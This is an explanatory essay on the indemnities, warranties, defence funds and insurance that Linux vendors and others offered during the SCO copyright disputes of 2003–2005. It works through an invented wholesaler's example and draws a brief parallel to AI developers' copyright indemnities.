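# What vendor indemnities during the Linux copyright fight suggest about AI liability

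## The SCO dispute and what an indemnity promises

The SCO–Linux disputes were a series of lawsuits and legal threats over the Linux operating system. They began in March 2003, when the SCO Group, a small Utah software company, sued IBM. SCO claimed to own Unix, an older operating system, and said that material from it had ended up in Linux. Within ten weeks it was also warning companies that merely ran Linux that they might be liable. Those companies had not written the code, and many had bought it from distributors such as Red Hat or SUSE, which package and support Linux. Some sellers responded by giving customers an indemnity, a contractual promise to bear another party's losses from a stated kind of legal claim. Others refused or offered something narrower.

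### Unix, Linux and SCO

Unix is an operating system, the software that connects a computer's hardware to the programs people run on it. AT&T's Bell Laboratories built it for AT&T's telephone business, and AT&T later licensed it to other large companies. IBM, Hewlett-Packard (HP) and Sun each adapted it to their own machines, and IBM called its version AIX. The rights passed from AT&T to the software company Novell in the early 1990s, and Novell sold its Unix business to the Santa Cruz Operation in 1995. Route Fifty's *SCO sues IBM over Unix* (2003) reports that Caldera, a Linux distributor, bought two divisions of that firm in 2000 and changed its name to the SCO Group in 2002. SCO had therefore been selling Linux for years before it attacked it. Its ownership of Unix was also in doubt, because Novell said in May 2003 that it had kept the copyrights, and a jury eventually agreed.

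Linux started as the hobby project of a student, Linus Torvalds. According to Moglen (2003), in *Questioning SCO*, the Linux kernel combined the work of tens of thousands of programmers and firms by 2003. (Eben Moglen, a law professor at Columbia, was also unpaid general counsel of the Free Software Foundation, so he was not a neutral observer.) Each contributor keeps the copyright in their own part and releases it under the GNU General Public License, or GPL, which lets anyone copy, change and pass on the code so long as they pass it on under the same terms. The GPL also disclaims all warranties and leaves the risk with the user. A company that bought a commercial program could look to the firm that wrote it, but no single firm wrote Linux. Unless a distributor chose to promise something, customers had no one to recover their losses from.

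### What SCO alleged and what it offered

SCO sued IBM in a Utah state court on 6 March 2003. The two companies had worked together on Project Monterey, an attempt to build a version of Unix for Intel's new 64-bit chips, until IBM pulled out in May 2001. In its *Complaint*, SCO alleged that IBM took confidential knowledge from that project, along with Unix code it held under its old AT&T licence, and put both into Linux. Part of SCO's argument was that Linux had been "the software equivalent of a bicycle" and could not have become a luxury car so quickly without Unix code and methods. SCO wanted $1 billion, according to Out-Law's *SCO sets prices for Linux users to buy their safety*.

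At this stage SCO was suing IBM for misappropriating trade secrets, breaking its contracts and competing unfairly, not for infringing copyright. Such claims apply mainly to the party that signed the contract or leaked the secret, and a retailer with Linux on its servers had done neither. SCO said in March that the case had "nothing to do with Linux or the open-source community", but it changed course two months later, as Galli (2003) reported in *SCO Warns Linux Users of Legal Liability*.

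SCO's *Letter To Linux Customers* (2003), dated 12 May, went to about 1,500 commercial users of Linux. In it, SCO's chief executive, Darl McBride, called Linux "in material part, an unauthorized derivative of UNIX". He wrote that SCO had evidence of Unix code in Linux, some of it altered to hide where it came from. He said that many unrelated and unknown developers had built Linux, and that nothing in the way they worked kept stolen code out. As a result, he wrote, distributors did not vouch for its legal integrity, so liability "may also rest with the end user". He compared SCO's plans to the music industry's campaign against copying.

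That last "therefore" does not follow, because whether a customer has infringed a copyright does not depend on its contract with the distributor. The missing warranty determines whether a customer who loses an infringement case can recover the loss from the seller. McBride had conflated the two questions, but the second was a real one, and Out-Law reported that the research firm Gartner was soon advising companies to take the threat seriously.

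On 21 July SCO (2003) announced that it had registered copyrights in Unix System V, the version from which commercial Unix systems descend, and that it would sell licences to companies running recent versions of Linux. A licence would protect the buyer from SCO's claims over past infringement and over future use of Linux in "run-only, binary format", meaning the buyer could run the compiled program but not change or redistribute the source code. Two weeks later SCO set the price at $699 for a server with one processor, rising to $1,399 after 15 October, according to eWeek's *SCO Sets Linux Price*, and $199 for a desktop. McBride put the number of Linux servers running SCO's software at more than 2.4 million. If their owners had paid the introductory $699 for each, SCO would have collected about $1.7 billion.

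Companies had to weigh this offer with almost no information about the disputed code, because SCO had not published it. SCO had offered to show some material to outsiders who signed non-disclosure agreements but, as Moglen pointed out, it had not shown the code to the distributors. In a copyright dispute, the firm that published the suspect text is usually shown both texts. In December 2003 SCO (2003) wrote to Linux users again, this time identifying a portion of the code and asserting that commercial use of Linux violated its copyright.

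### Why a mere user can face a claim

Moglen based his argument on a comparison with reading a plagiarised novel, which does not infringe copyright. A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute a work, but no exclusive right over its use. A publisher who thinks a bestseller plagiarises its own book sues the author or the rival publisher, not the readers.

Software differs because running a program involves copying it. In *MAI v. Peak* (1993), reprinted by Digital Law Online, a federal appeals court held that loading a program into a computer's working memory makes a "copy" under the Copyright Act. Neuberger, a lawyer quoted in TechWorld's *SCO names first target in Linux copyright battle*, applied this to people who buy a machine with the software already installed, because they make a copy when the program loads. Congress has softened the rule by letting the owner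 of a copy duplicate it as needed to run it on one machine, or for maintenance and archiving. But companies rarely use only one machine, and Moglen conceded that a company does need a licence if it installs a single copy of Linux on a thousand servers.

Moglen replied that Linux users already had a licence, the GPL. This works for code whose owner put it into Linux willingly. It does not obviously work for code that somebody else added without the owner's permission, which is what SCO alleged, because only the owner can license it. Moglen also argued that SCO had licensed whatever it owned in the kernel to everyone, because it had itself distributed Linux under the GPL for years. The source code was still on SCO's download site on 21 July 2003, the day it announced its own licence. SCO officials answered that distributing a work is different from contributing code to it, and that the GPL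 covers only works in which the copyright holder has placed a notice. Moglen thought this hopeless, because such notices appear throughout the kernel and nobody denied that SCO had shipped it commercially. He was probably right, but a customer would have had to pay lawyers to establish it.

Ignorance is not a complete defence either. The U.S. Code's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies* (2010) defines an infringer as "anyone" who violates one of the exclusive rights, and a user who had no reason to suspect infringement is still liable. The owner can claim its actual losses plus any profits the infringer made from the work, or it can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Statutory damages run from $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, as the court thinks just. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer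 had no reason to suspect it. The amounts are the same in *Remedies for infringement* (2024).

According to the House of Representatives report that govinfo, the government's publishing site, reprints beside the statute, one infringer of one work owes one award, however many times it infringed. At the time, Neuberger wrongly spoke of up to $150,000 "per infringement". So, in effect, did a lawyer quoted by the journalist Tyler in *Linux customer indemnification*, who warned that the fallout for a firm with thousands of seats could be huge. On that reading, a company with 400 servers might owe $60 million. If SCO's claim rested on a single registered work, the statutory maximum was $150,000 for the whole company.

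The timing of SCO's registrations further reduced the threat. Congress intended statutory damages partly to encourage registration, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, and an owner generally cannot claim them for infringement that began before registration. SCO announced its registrations in July 2003, so a company that had been running Linux since 2001 had a good argument that SCO could recover only actual losses from it.

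A lawsuit was still expensive. A court can order a defendant to stop using the work and can have infringing copies destroyed, which might hurt a firm that runs its warehouse on Linux more than the damages would. By Tyler's estimate, specialist copyright lawyers charged at least two to three times the $200 an hour of a small-town attorney, so a small company could win its case and still go out of business.

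### The parts of an indemnity

Marlow Supply, an invented wholesaler, runs Linux on 400 single-processor servers. It receives a letter demanding that it buy a licence at $699 a server, or $279,600 in total. Marlow refuses, and the sender sues. Marlow spends $2 million on lawyers and loses. The court awards $1 million in damages and orders Marlow to stop running the disputed code. What would an indemnity from its Linux seller have been worth?

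An indemnity's protection depends first on which claims it covers. A seller can promise protection against one named claimant, against copyright claims but not patent claims, or against any claim that the product infringes someone's rights. HP's promise covered only claims by SCO. If Marlow had that promise and its letter came from anyone else, the promise would not protect it.

The duty to defend is the part of an indemnity that requires the seller to run and pay for the customer's legal defence. It is worth money even when a claim is baseless, because the lawsuit still needs answering. In exchange, the customer lets the seller pick the lawyers, choose the arguments and usually decide whether to settle. Tyler described a weaker form, in which the customer stays in charge of the case and the seller helps with resources and sometimes with funds.

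The duty to pay applies only at the end of a case, when the seller covers the damages a court awards or a settlement the seller has approved. Customers tend to look at this duty first, though in a dispute like Marlow's the lawyers cost twice as much as the judgment.

Most sellers cap what they will pay under the promise. Two caps can look almost identical in a sales brochure, so a buyer needs to know from the contract what counts towards the cap. Suppose Marlow's seller sets a cap of $750,000. If the cap applies to damages alone, as Novell's did, the seller pays all $2 million of the legal fees and $750,000 of the damages, and Marlow pays the remaining $250,000. If legal fees also count towards the cap, the seller pays $750,000 in total and Marlow pays $2.25 million.

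Indemnities also have exclusions, which are situations where the promise does not apply. The standard exclusion applies when customers modify the code, a serious limit for Linux because people choose it partly so they can modify it. A broad exclusion frees the seller as soon as the customer changes anything, while a narrow one frees it only if the customer's change caused the infringement. Novell's lawyers settled on the narrow reading after what Tyler called "much confusion" about it.

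Finally, the customer has to meet certain conditions to be covered. Typically it must have bought from that seller and kept up a paid support contract. When a claim arrives, it must usually notify the seller promptly, hand over the defence, cooperate, and admit nothing. Coverage also depends on how the contract defines a claim. SCO's letter of May 2003 demanded no sum and started no lawsuit, so a promise to defend customers against "suits" would not have covered a company that had received only the letter.

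Even with a generous indemnity, the customer is still the defendant. The court's judgment is against Marlow, so if the seller has gone bankrupt by then, Marlow pays.

### Other kinds of protection

Red Hat offered a replacement warranty, which is a promise to replace infringing code but does not cover damages or legal costs. The warranty would let Marlow comply with the court order and keep its servers running on clean code. It would also prevent further infringement, but it would not cover the $3 million.

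A covenant not to sue comes from the rights holder, who promises not to bring claims against a named group. SCO's licence worked much like a covenant that customers had to buy. Such a promise settles the dispute with that rights holder but does not protect against claims from anyone else. It is also only useful if the company making it owns the rights, and companies that bought SCO's licence turned out to have paid a firm that did not own the copyrights.

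A legal defence fund is money that an industry group or a company sets aside to help people sued by a rights holder. Open Source Development Labs (OSDL), an industry body that backed Linux, announced one in January 2004, according to CRN's *SCO Sues AutoZone For Copyright Infringement*. When SCO sued AutoZone, a chain of car-parts shops, that March, OSDL's chief executive said the fund might pay part of the retailer's legal costs, eWeek reported. Payment from such funds is usually uncertain, because the people who run them choose whom to help, and a company in Marlow's position normally has no contract to enforce.

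Insurance does give Marlow a contract, with a company that has no stake in Linux. Marlow pays a yearly premium, and the insurer covers losses above a deductible and up to a limit. Insurers generally don't cover disputes the customer already knew about, so Marlow needed the policy before the letter came. Insurers make money by spreading independent losses over many customers, but a claim against Linux itself is a correlated risk, meaning that one cause produces losses for many customers at once and the losses don't average out. A seller that indemnifies all its customers has the same problem.

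For Marlow, with the sums above, the outcomes compare as follows. The terms of the fund and the policy are invented too.

| Protection | Marlow's legal costs and damages | Can it keep running its servers? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | Only if it replaces the code itself |
| Indemnity, $750,000 cap on damages only | $250,000 | Only if the seller also replaces the code |
| Indemnity, $750,000 cap on everything | $2.25 million | Only if the seller also replaces the code |
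| Replacement warranty | $3 million | Yes |
| Covenant not to sue, bought from the claimant at the outset | None, but a fee of $279,600 | Yes, unmodified |
| Defence fund that pays half the legal fees | $2 million | Only if it replaces the code itself |
| Insurance, $2 million limit above a $250,000 deductible | $1 million, plus premiums | Only if it replaces the code itself |

Without protection, Marlow does best by paying the claimant $279,600. The case for paying would be almost as strong if Marlow were certain to win, because it would spend $2 million on legal fees that it might never recover. If its vendor has an uncapped duty to defend it, Marlow can afford to refuse.

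Since 2023, several AI developers have made similar promises to business customers, offering to defend them and to pay if a rights holder sues over a model's output. People disagree about whether these promises persuade hesitant companies to adopt a product or only reassure those that would have bought it anyway. The promises might deter lawsuits by making customers more willing to fight, or attract them by giving plaintiffs a richer party to collect from. People also disagree about whether they concentrate the market among the few sellers wealthy enough to make them.

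## The case that the seller should carry the risk

HP was the first major Linux seller to offer an indemnity. On 24 September 2003 it promised to defend customers who got Linux from it if SCO sued them, and to cover their losses. Martin Fink, the vice president who ran HP's Linux business, said HP was "protecting the customer while the other vendors sit on their haunches", as Computerworld New Zealand reported. That was unfair to IBM and Red Hat, which were both fighting SCO in court, but Fink said of such lawsuits, "From a customer's perspective, that didn't solve the problem," in the interview behind *The greening of Linux* (2003). A case against SCO might take years, and a company buying servers that autumn wanted to know who would pay if SCO sued it in the meantime.

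The sellers who offered indemnities argued that a firm should pay for problems with Linux if it earns money from the software, can examine the code better than its customers can, and can survive a lawsuit. HP, Novell and Sun all stood to win business by making this argument. Laura DiDio, an analyst at the research firm Yankee Group, made the case at greatest length and had the least patience with sellers who refused to offer indemnities.

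### What HP, Novell and Sun promised

HP's promise covered only claims by SCO, and HP's Linux marketing manager, Jeffrey Wade, told Tyler that it had no cap on legal fees or damages. Customers had to get their Linux from HP, hold a support contract, sign an addendum and not modify the source code. Basic support started at about $30, according to Datamation. According to Computerworld Australia's *HP to indemnify Linux customers* (2003), HP's lawyers would run the defence and existing customers could join at no extra charge. The promise covered the kernel and every open-source package that HP shipped with Linux, according to Claybrook's *HP Leaps Ahead of the Competition by Indemnifying Linux* (2003). Fink would not say whether the promise would still apply if another company bought SCO, which was a serious gap because it covered only one claimant.

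Reporters who covered Fink's press call disagreed about whether the customer also had to run Linux on an HP machine. Datamation reported him as saying that the protection would still apply if a customer ran a copy bought through HP on a competitor's device. Miller, in *HP says it isn’t in cahoots with SCO on ‘IP indemnification program’*, reported that a customer could install the software on an old HP laptop and keep the protection, but not on a Toshiba. Claybrook, Computerworld New Zealand and, later, Wade also listed HP hardware as a condition. DiDio (2004), in *Indemnification Becomes Open Source's Nightmare and Microsoft's Blessing*, listed it too, but added that HP would consider exceptions case by case, which may explain the confusion. A buyer should have assumed that it needed HP hardware unless HP had agreed otherwise in writing.

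HP was no clearer about modified code. Fink said on the call that any change to the source would end the coverage, even in parts of Linux that SCO had never claimed. Wade later told Tyler that HP would not cover the customer's changes but would still cover the rest. Miller asked Fink whether a customer would lose protection by deleting the start-up screen from the OpenOffice.org office suite, a two-line change, and Fink could not or would not say. Security patches did not end the coverage if they came from a distributor that worked with HP. Fink thought the question rarely came up, because almost nobody changed the source. He put the share at one user in 10,000 according to Miller and one in 100,000 according to Datamation.

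Novell followed in January 2004, as it completed its purchase of the German distributor SUSE. Its indemnity covered copyright claims by anyone, on any brand of hardware, but only for SUSE's enterprise server product. In its announcement, Novell required customers to buy upgrade protection and a support contract, and Tyler found that the criteria shut out small businesses and individuals.

Novell also set a cap, which DiDio and others gave as "$1.5 million or 125%" of what the customer had paid, without saying which figure counted. Novell's spokesman, Bruce Lowry, told Computerworld Australia that the limit was "whichever figure is lower". The 125% limit therefore applied to any customer that had spent less than $1.2 million, so a firm with $400,000 of purchases would have a cap of $500,000. The cap covered only damages, and Novell would pay legal fees on top.

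Sun already indemnified customers for Solaris, its version of Unix, and for its Java Desktop System, a Linux package for office computers, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Jonathan Schwartz, who ran Sun's software business, complained in *HP to Protect Customers From Linux Claims* (Galli, 2003) that IBM and Dell refused to do the same. He accused them of using the open-source community "to harvest revenue" while leaving the risk with unpaid contributors and unprotected users. Sun competed with both companies and stood to gain from the criticism, but the principle behind it is reasonable. When one company profits from a product and another bears its legal risk, the first has little reason to care how large that risk is.

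### What large buyers were used to

DiDio argued that companies buying commercial software were used to having indemnity included in the price, so Linux sellers would have to match it to win those customers. She accepted that any one company was unlikely to be sued, and thought a lawsuit was about as likely as a tax audit. But people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down, and she thought a company loses as soon as it is sued, whatever the verdict. She cited an American Intellectual Property Law Association survey that put the median cost of defending a patent suit with $25 million at stake at $4 million, and at $6 million to $8 million in large cities. SCO was alleging copyright infringement, so the figures don't apply directly, but they explain why a finance director might care about a claim that the company would probably defeat.

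She also claimed that the law required firms in banking, healthcare, government and other regulated fields to have indemnification. She named no such law, and this is the weakest part of her case. Indemnity was also less standard than she claimed. Claybrook, a Linux analyst, wrote that sellers of proprietary software generally indemnified some of their products for some of their users, and didn't cover other companies' code at all. An analyst on HP's call made much the same point to Fink. Claybrook praised HP for going further and vouching for the work of thousands of strangers. He later told Computerworld Australia that "anybody that sells code should indemnify their customers".

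DiDio's evidence of demand came from a Yankee Group survey. In June 2003, 8% of businesses said they were concerned about indemnification for Linux, and by late 2004 the figure was 45%. The second figure covers only organisations with more than 5,000 employees, and DiDio didn't say whether the first did too, so some of the rise may come from comparing different groups. The 45% was made up of 19% who called indemnity a top priority and 26% who were only "somewhat concerned", while the other 55% said it didn't concern them. Fink likewise said HP had not found its customers worried about the lawsuit and had made its offer "to mitigate the risk of choosing Linux", according to ESJ's *HP Indemnifies Customers Against Linux Liability*. So only a minority of large buyers seem to have wanted indemnity badly, though such a minority can still spend a lot of money.

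### Why the seller may bear the risk more cheaply

The economic case for indemnity is that the seller can usually carry the risk more cheaply than the customer. If a risk costs the customer $100 to bear and the seller $40, the seller can take it on, add $60 to the price, and leave both better off. If customers could carry the risk more cheaply, it would make sense for them to keep it, even if every buyer wanted protection.

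One reason for the gap is that HP could assess the risk more easily than its customers could. If a thousand customers each hired an expert to compare Linux with Unix, they would pay for the same work a thousand times, and most had no lawful way to see the Unix code. HP held a Unix licence and had to do the work only once. Fink said the company had gone through "our internal due diligence process" and found a risk it was willing to take for its customers.

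Novell was even better placed, as a former owner of Unix. Besides the copyrights, it claimed a right under its agreements with SCO to license the technology to its own customers, and a right to act on SCO's behalf under the old Unix licences. If those claims were good, a SUSE customer whom SCO sued might already have had permission to use the disputed code. Novell said its indemnity programme rested partly on these rights, so it was taking on a risk that it might be able to eliminate. It would not have this advantage against a claimant other than SCO.

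Legal costs are another reason for the seller to carry the risk. SCO would have brought much the same claim against every Linux user, so lawyers who had prepared one defence could reuse most of it. If 50 customers each spent $2 million on separate defences, they would spend $100 million in total, while a seller defending all 50 might spend a small fraction of that. DiDio, attacking IBM's refusal to indemnify, wrote that if SCO's suit was baseless, indemnification would cost IBM nothing. That ignores legal fees, though IBM could have defended the claims for less than its customers could.

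Sellers had less control over the risk than over their own products. In its *Form 10-K* for 2004, Novell told investors that its open-source products consisted mainly of components from independent developers "over whom we exercise no control". Novell could inspect the code and replace parts of it, but it could not stop a stranger from contributing stolen code. Customers could also increase the risk, which is partly why the exclusion for modified code exists. Miller, who disliked the HP offer, conceded that without a rule like this, somebody would deliberately add SCO's code to an HP machine to force a fight.

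Correlated risk also limits who can make such a promise. Suppose a seller has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, about ten customers lose, and the seller pays around $10 million and almost never more than $20 million. If a single court ruling decides every case, the seller has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected cost is $10 million either way, but only a very large company could credibly make the promise in the second case.

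HP announced in *HP Sets Industry-first Milestone* (June 2005) that it had shipped more than 1 million Linux servers since 1998. Licences for a million single-processor servers would have cost $699 million at SCO's introductory price of $699 each, and about $1.4 billion at the later price of $1,399. These figures are a crude estimate of HP's exposure. They are too high in that they include servers HP sold after making the promise and servers whose owners never signed up for it, but they also leave out legal fees and the higher prices SCO charged for servers with several processors. A court would not have been bound by SCO's price list, although the fee a customer should have paid is a natural starting point for calculating a copyright owner's losses.

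HP could probably have survived that. It had $2.5 billion in Linux-related revenue in its 2003 financial year (Galli, 2004, *HP Sets Record With $2.5B in Linux-Based Revenue*), though it didn't specify what it was counting. The lower estimate is a little over a quarter of that revenue, and the higher one is more than half. Novell was risking much less. It reported $7 million in revenue from SUSE server subscriptions for the last quarter of its 2004 financial year. At that rate a year of subscriptions would bring in $28 million, and if every customer qualified and lost, the cap would limit Novell's damages to about $35 million.

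### What the promise told buyers

Customers may also learn something about the risk from an indemnity. Economists call an action a signal when it is cheaper for someone with good news than for someone with bad news, so outsiders can learn from seeing it. A used-car dealer can offer a warranty cheaply on a car they know is sound, but not on one they know has a failing gearbox.

In *Linux luminaries weigh in on HP's SCO indemnification*, Eric Raymond, a prominent open-source advocate, took HP's offer as a sign that the company "obviously doesn't think SCO is going to win its case". He reasoned that HP, a Unix licensee for many years, could have sided with SCO for free if it had seen a substantial risk. It might even have profited, because Linux was eating into sales of HP's own expensive version of Unix. Instead, HP made an open-ended promise.

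A customer can infer from a seller's indemnity a rough upper limit on how likely the seller thinks it is to have to pay. Let *p* be the seller's estimate of that chance, *L* the amount it would pay, and *B* the extra profit it expects from offering the indemnity. The offer is worth making only if *p* × *L* is less than *B*, so *p* must be below *B* / *L*. If HP expected $35 million in extra profit and faced a loss of $699 million, it must have put SCO's chance of winning below about 5%.

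A cap weakens the inference. Suppose Novell would make $80,000 profit on a firm's $400,000 of purchases and could win the sale only by promising to indemnify it. Novell would pay at most $500,000 in damages, so the promise is profitable as long as the chance of a full payout is under 16%. The uncapped legal fees lower that threshold, but Novell could still have been much less sure than HP and made the same offer. (Both profit figures are invented.) But Novell also published its correspondence with SCO, so customers' lawyers could judge its claim to Unix for themselves.

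The signal also depends on whether the seller bears real risk. Sun had signed a licensing agreement with SCO earlier in 2003, so it risked less by expressing confidence. Fink told reporters that HP had "not signed any deal with SCO" and had paid it nothing. That mattered because, with a secret settlement, the indemnity would have cost HP almost nothing, and customers could not have used it to judge the strength of SCO's case.

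SCO said HP's indemnity offer reaffirmed that Linux users faced legal risks, and that HP, unlike other Linux sellers, was acknowledging problems with the code. But Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Computerworld New Zealand that HP was admitting only that SCO might attack its customers, which SCO had been threatening to do for months. His reading is more plausible, since a company that thought SCO was right would have had no reason to offer unlimited cover.

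But a seller might also make the promise mainly to increase sales. Customers needed a support contract to qualify, and SCO's spokesman called the offer "a revenue opportunity" for HP. Raymond himself thought HP was partly trying to outdo IBM. The larger those gains were, the weaker the promise was as evidence of HP's view of the lawsuit. In the same article as Raymond, Bruce Perens, another open-source advocate, dismissed the indemnity as "easy to offer" because SCO had no chance of winning. If he was right, the indemnity protected HP's customers against something that wouldn't happen, though Raymond thought HP was telling them roughly the same thing.

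### Buying the protection from an insurer

A company that couldn't get a good promise from its seller could, in principle, buy cover elsewhere. LinuxDevices' *Startup pronounces Linux kernel clean, offers legal services and insurance* (2004) reported that Open Source Risk Management (OSRM), a New York start-up with fifteen employees, began offering it in April 2004. OSRM had compared the Linux kernel with versions of Unix, found no infringement to the best of its knowledge, and would indemnify anyone using an unmodified kernel from either of the two current series. It relied on reinsurance, meaning that bigger insurance companies had agreed to bear its losses. It charged about 3% of the maximum cover, or $30,000 a year for $1 million.

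OSRM's chief executive argued that sellers' promises typically repaid only what the customer had spent. That was roughly true of Novell's cap on damages, but not of HP's promise. To compare the two kinds of protection, suppose that Marlow Supply, the invented wholesaler, has spent $400,000 on SUSE Linux and again runs up $2 million in legal fees and $1 million in damages. Suppose also that legal fees count towards the limit of an OSRM policy and that the policy's price rises in proportion to its cover.

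| Protection | Yearly price | Seller or insurer pays | Marlow pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novell's indemnity | None beyond its purchases | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| OSRM, $1 million of cover | $30,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| OSRM, $2.5 million of cover | $75,000 | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| OSRM, $3 million of cover | $90,000 | $3 million | None |

Marlow would have to pay OSRM $75,000 a year, or 19% of everything it had spent on Linux, to match the protection Novell included for free. The $1 million policy would pay more than Novell if legal fees were low and damages were high. With $200,000 in fees and $3 million in damages, for example, Novell would pay $700,000. The policy would also protect Marlow whichever distributor's kernel it ran, as long as OSRM had certified the code.

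OSRM offered a shared legal team, at $100,000 a year, to companies that had already received a demand letter and so could no longer insure against it.

The 3% price was partly guesswork. If every claim were paid in full, OSRM would break even, before its own expenses, with one claim a year for every 33 customers. In August 2004 it announced a policy against patent claims at the same rate, $150,000 a year for $5 million of cover. A reader of the news site LWN, commenting on its article *OSRM's patent study* (2004), did a similar calculation and thought it assumed far too many claims, given how few Linux users had faced such suits. Perens, by then on OSRM's board, replied that the price also had to cover lawyers and reinsurance, and admitted that "we don't have lawsuit history to go on". He added that OSRM would pool the risk of companies big enough to attract lawsuits but too small to defeat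 them easily, and would fight where a single company might settle.

The patent policy shows why this was a hard business. OSRM launched it alongside a study that found 283 patents that might cause trouble for Linux, and LWN pointed out that a company selling patent insurance had every reason to make that list long. The policy covered only the kernel, a small part of what customers ran. Under the GPL, OSRM could hardly settle a patent claim for its customers alone, because the licence would have to extend to everyone using the code. This created a free-rider problem, since the whole community could benefit from a settlement that only policyholders had paid for, and each company had a reason to wait for others to buy.

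In November 2004, DiDio was still advising companies that chose Linux to set money aside for outside indemnification. In 2005 OSRM, the Lloyd's of London underwriter Kiln and the broker Miller launched a policy for a different risk, with up to $10 million of cover, as Out-Law reported. It covered a company's losses when that company had itself broken an open-source licence, for example by distributing a product containing GPL code without releasing the source. Those losses included lost profits from a product the company had to withdraw. A Forrester analyst called the policy "fairly narrow" and said it suited commercial software firms better than ordinary users of Linux.

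It would not have helped Marlow, whose problem was a stranger's claim against the code itself. Insurers had reason to prefer the new risk, because one company's mistake with a licence doesn't make another company's more likely.

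## The case for fighting the claim or replacing the code

IBM had 6,300 Linux customers by January 2004 and would not indemnify any of them, according to Linux Today's *A Defiant IBM says Linux Indemnification is Unnecessary*. Red Hat also refused, though it sued SCO and promised to replace any infringing code. Both companies saved money by refusing, but they could also argue that winning in court or removing the code would stop SCO from pressing its claim, while paying a customer's bills would not.

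### IBM's refusal

Days after HP offered its indemnity in September 2003, Bob Samson, who ran systems sales at IBM, explained in a memo to his staff why IBM would not offer one. E-Commerce Times' *IBM Withholds Indemnity as It Expands SCO Countersuit* quoted him as writing that most indemnities are "narrowly drawn" and that customers often void them by modifying the code or combining it with other code. This was fair criticism of HP's promise, which covered one claimant and excluded customers' changes, but IBM could have written a broader one. According to CRN's *IBM Ducks Indemnification Of Linux Users, Files Counterclaims Against SCO*, Samson also told staff that HP covered only machines sold after 1 October. HP had said, however, that existing customers could join.

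Jim Stallings, the general manager of IBM's Linux business, told eWeek a few months later that the main reason was that "you can indemnify, but it doesn't resolve the major issue". An indemnity changed who paid when SCO sued a customer, but SCO could still sue other customers, and companies that bought from a different seller or downloaded Linux for free were as exposed as before. Stallings wanted a judge to "state the facts and deliver a decision" so that everybody could move on, and IBM was already paying to fight SCO in court.

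He added that customers had "layers of protection" from Red Hat, Novell and the OSDL defence fund, to which IBM contributed. Suppose Marlow Supply, with its $2 million in legal fees and $1 million in damages, ran Linux on IBM servers. If it had chosen SUSE and met Novell's conditions, it would have had an indemnity, which IBM had called unnecessary. If it had chosen Red Hat, it would have had a right to new code and could have asked the fund for help with its legal fees, but would have had to pay the damages itself.

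Irving Wladawsky-Berger, another IBM executive, went a little further in CRN's *Despite Peer Pressure, IBM Sticks To No Indemnification Policy*, saying "The right thing will happen" and "It's definitely not buyer beware." No customer could have enforced those assurances. IBM's executives also said that only a court verdict might change their minds. By then customers would have been asking IBM to take on a known loss, which it would have had much less reason to accept.

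Lawrence Rosen, a lawyer who advised the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, had a better argument that IBM's fight protected users. Rosen's (2003) *Q&A re: SCO vs. IBM*, written at OSDL's request, assumed the worst case, in which SCO won and IBM paid $1 billion for the use of SCO's code in Linux. Rosen argued that SCO could not then collect the same damages from users, because courts usually don't allow a claimant to recover twice for one loss. This is a good answer on damages, at least where SCO claimed its actual losses. But it would not have helped a user whom SCO sued before the IBM case ended, and it does not address legal fees, which made up two-thirds of Marlow's bill.

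### Red Hat's lawsuit and replacement warranty

Red Hat sued SCO in a federal court in Delaware on 4 August 2003. It asked for a declaratory judgment that it had not infringed SCO's copyrights or trade secrets, which would settle the question without waiting for SCO to sue. Hachman (2003) reported in *Red Hat Attacks, Sues SCO* that Red Hat also accused SCO of trade libel and false advertising, and wanted an order to stop SCO from suggesting that Red Hat's customers were violating its rights. Matthew Szulik, Red Hat's chief executive, said the company would not indemnify customers because seeking an injunction was the right first step.

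The suit might also have forced SCO to identify the disputed code, as LWN pointed out in its *Weekly Edition for August 7, 2003*. Developers could then have checked where the code came from and removed anything SCO owned. In an open letter that September, Raymond and Perens offered to do much the same if SCO would specify the code "file by file and line by line". SCO had little reason to accept, since it could not charge for a system known to be free of its code. Its finance chief had offered to show Red Hat "example after example" of infringement, but only under a confidentiality agreement, which would have made it hard for Red Hat to tell the kernel's developers what to replace.

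Rosen thought developers would replace any infringing code within weeks. That is plausible if somebody had pasted blocks of Unix into Linux, but less so if a court accepted SCO's broader claim that Linux was a derivative of Unix, because the problem might then be the kernel's design rather than specific files.

In January 2004 Red Hat announced a replacement warranty for every subscriber to its enterprise product, which many large customers already had. The warranty would keep a customer's servers running after a court order, unlike an indemnity that only pays money. It also cost Red Hat little, because under the GPL any developer's fix to the kernel would be available to all, and Red Hat would mainly have to test it and send it out. Customers gained less than they might have thought, since they could have downloaded the repaired kernel anyway. They were paying for prompt, tested delivery.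 Red Hat's spokeswoman confirmed to Tyler that the company would not pay for a customer's defence or for past infringement.

Red Hat set up a $1 million fund for legal expenses. CRN's *Red Hat Steps Up To Plate With Open-Source Now Fund* reported that it would help customers with their legal costs, but Red Hat had described it as being for companies that develop software under the GPL and non-profits that support them. Under that description, Marlow would not qualify because it only runs Linux.

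### Whether users needed protection

Pamela Jones, who ran Groklaw, a website that followed SCO's lawsuits, doubted that anyone needed an indemnity if they could accept the risk of a lawsuit. In a letter that Tyler quoted, she wrote that "the GPL is your protection and the open methodology of the Linux kernel". Her point about the GPL has the same gap as Moglen's argument, since only the owner of code can license it. Her point about open methods adds to his argument, because anyone can investigate where Linux's published source code came from. Jones acted on this by leading a project in which more than 400 volunteers traced the ownership of Unix copyrights.

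OSRM, the start-up that sold insurance for Linux users, paid for that project, according to Open Source Risk Management (2004), and Jones became its director of litigation research. She told Vaughan-Nichols (2004), in *Open-Source Insurance Is Arriving*, that no single vendor could afford to indemnify customers who modify their code. She also conceded to Tyler's readers that large companies used to indemnity "should be able to get it", because a lawsuit is a distraction even when the defendant is in the right. Even if she was right that users were not infringing, customers would still have to pay to prove it.

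Perens was blunter, calling indemnification "really meaningless" in *Linux luminaries weigh in on HP's SCO indemnification*. He argued that the companies offering it would refund only the price of the software, not the customer's real damages, so buyers would get nothing they could not get by downloading the software for free. He thought SCO's claims were equally meaningless.

OSRM's chief executive later made the same complaint. It was roughly true of Novell's cap on damages but not of HP's promise. Perens knew HP well from his two years there as a senior Linux strategist, but he was commenting by email on a promise HP had only just announced.

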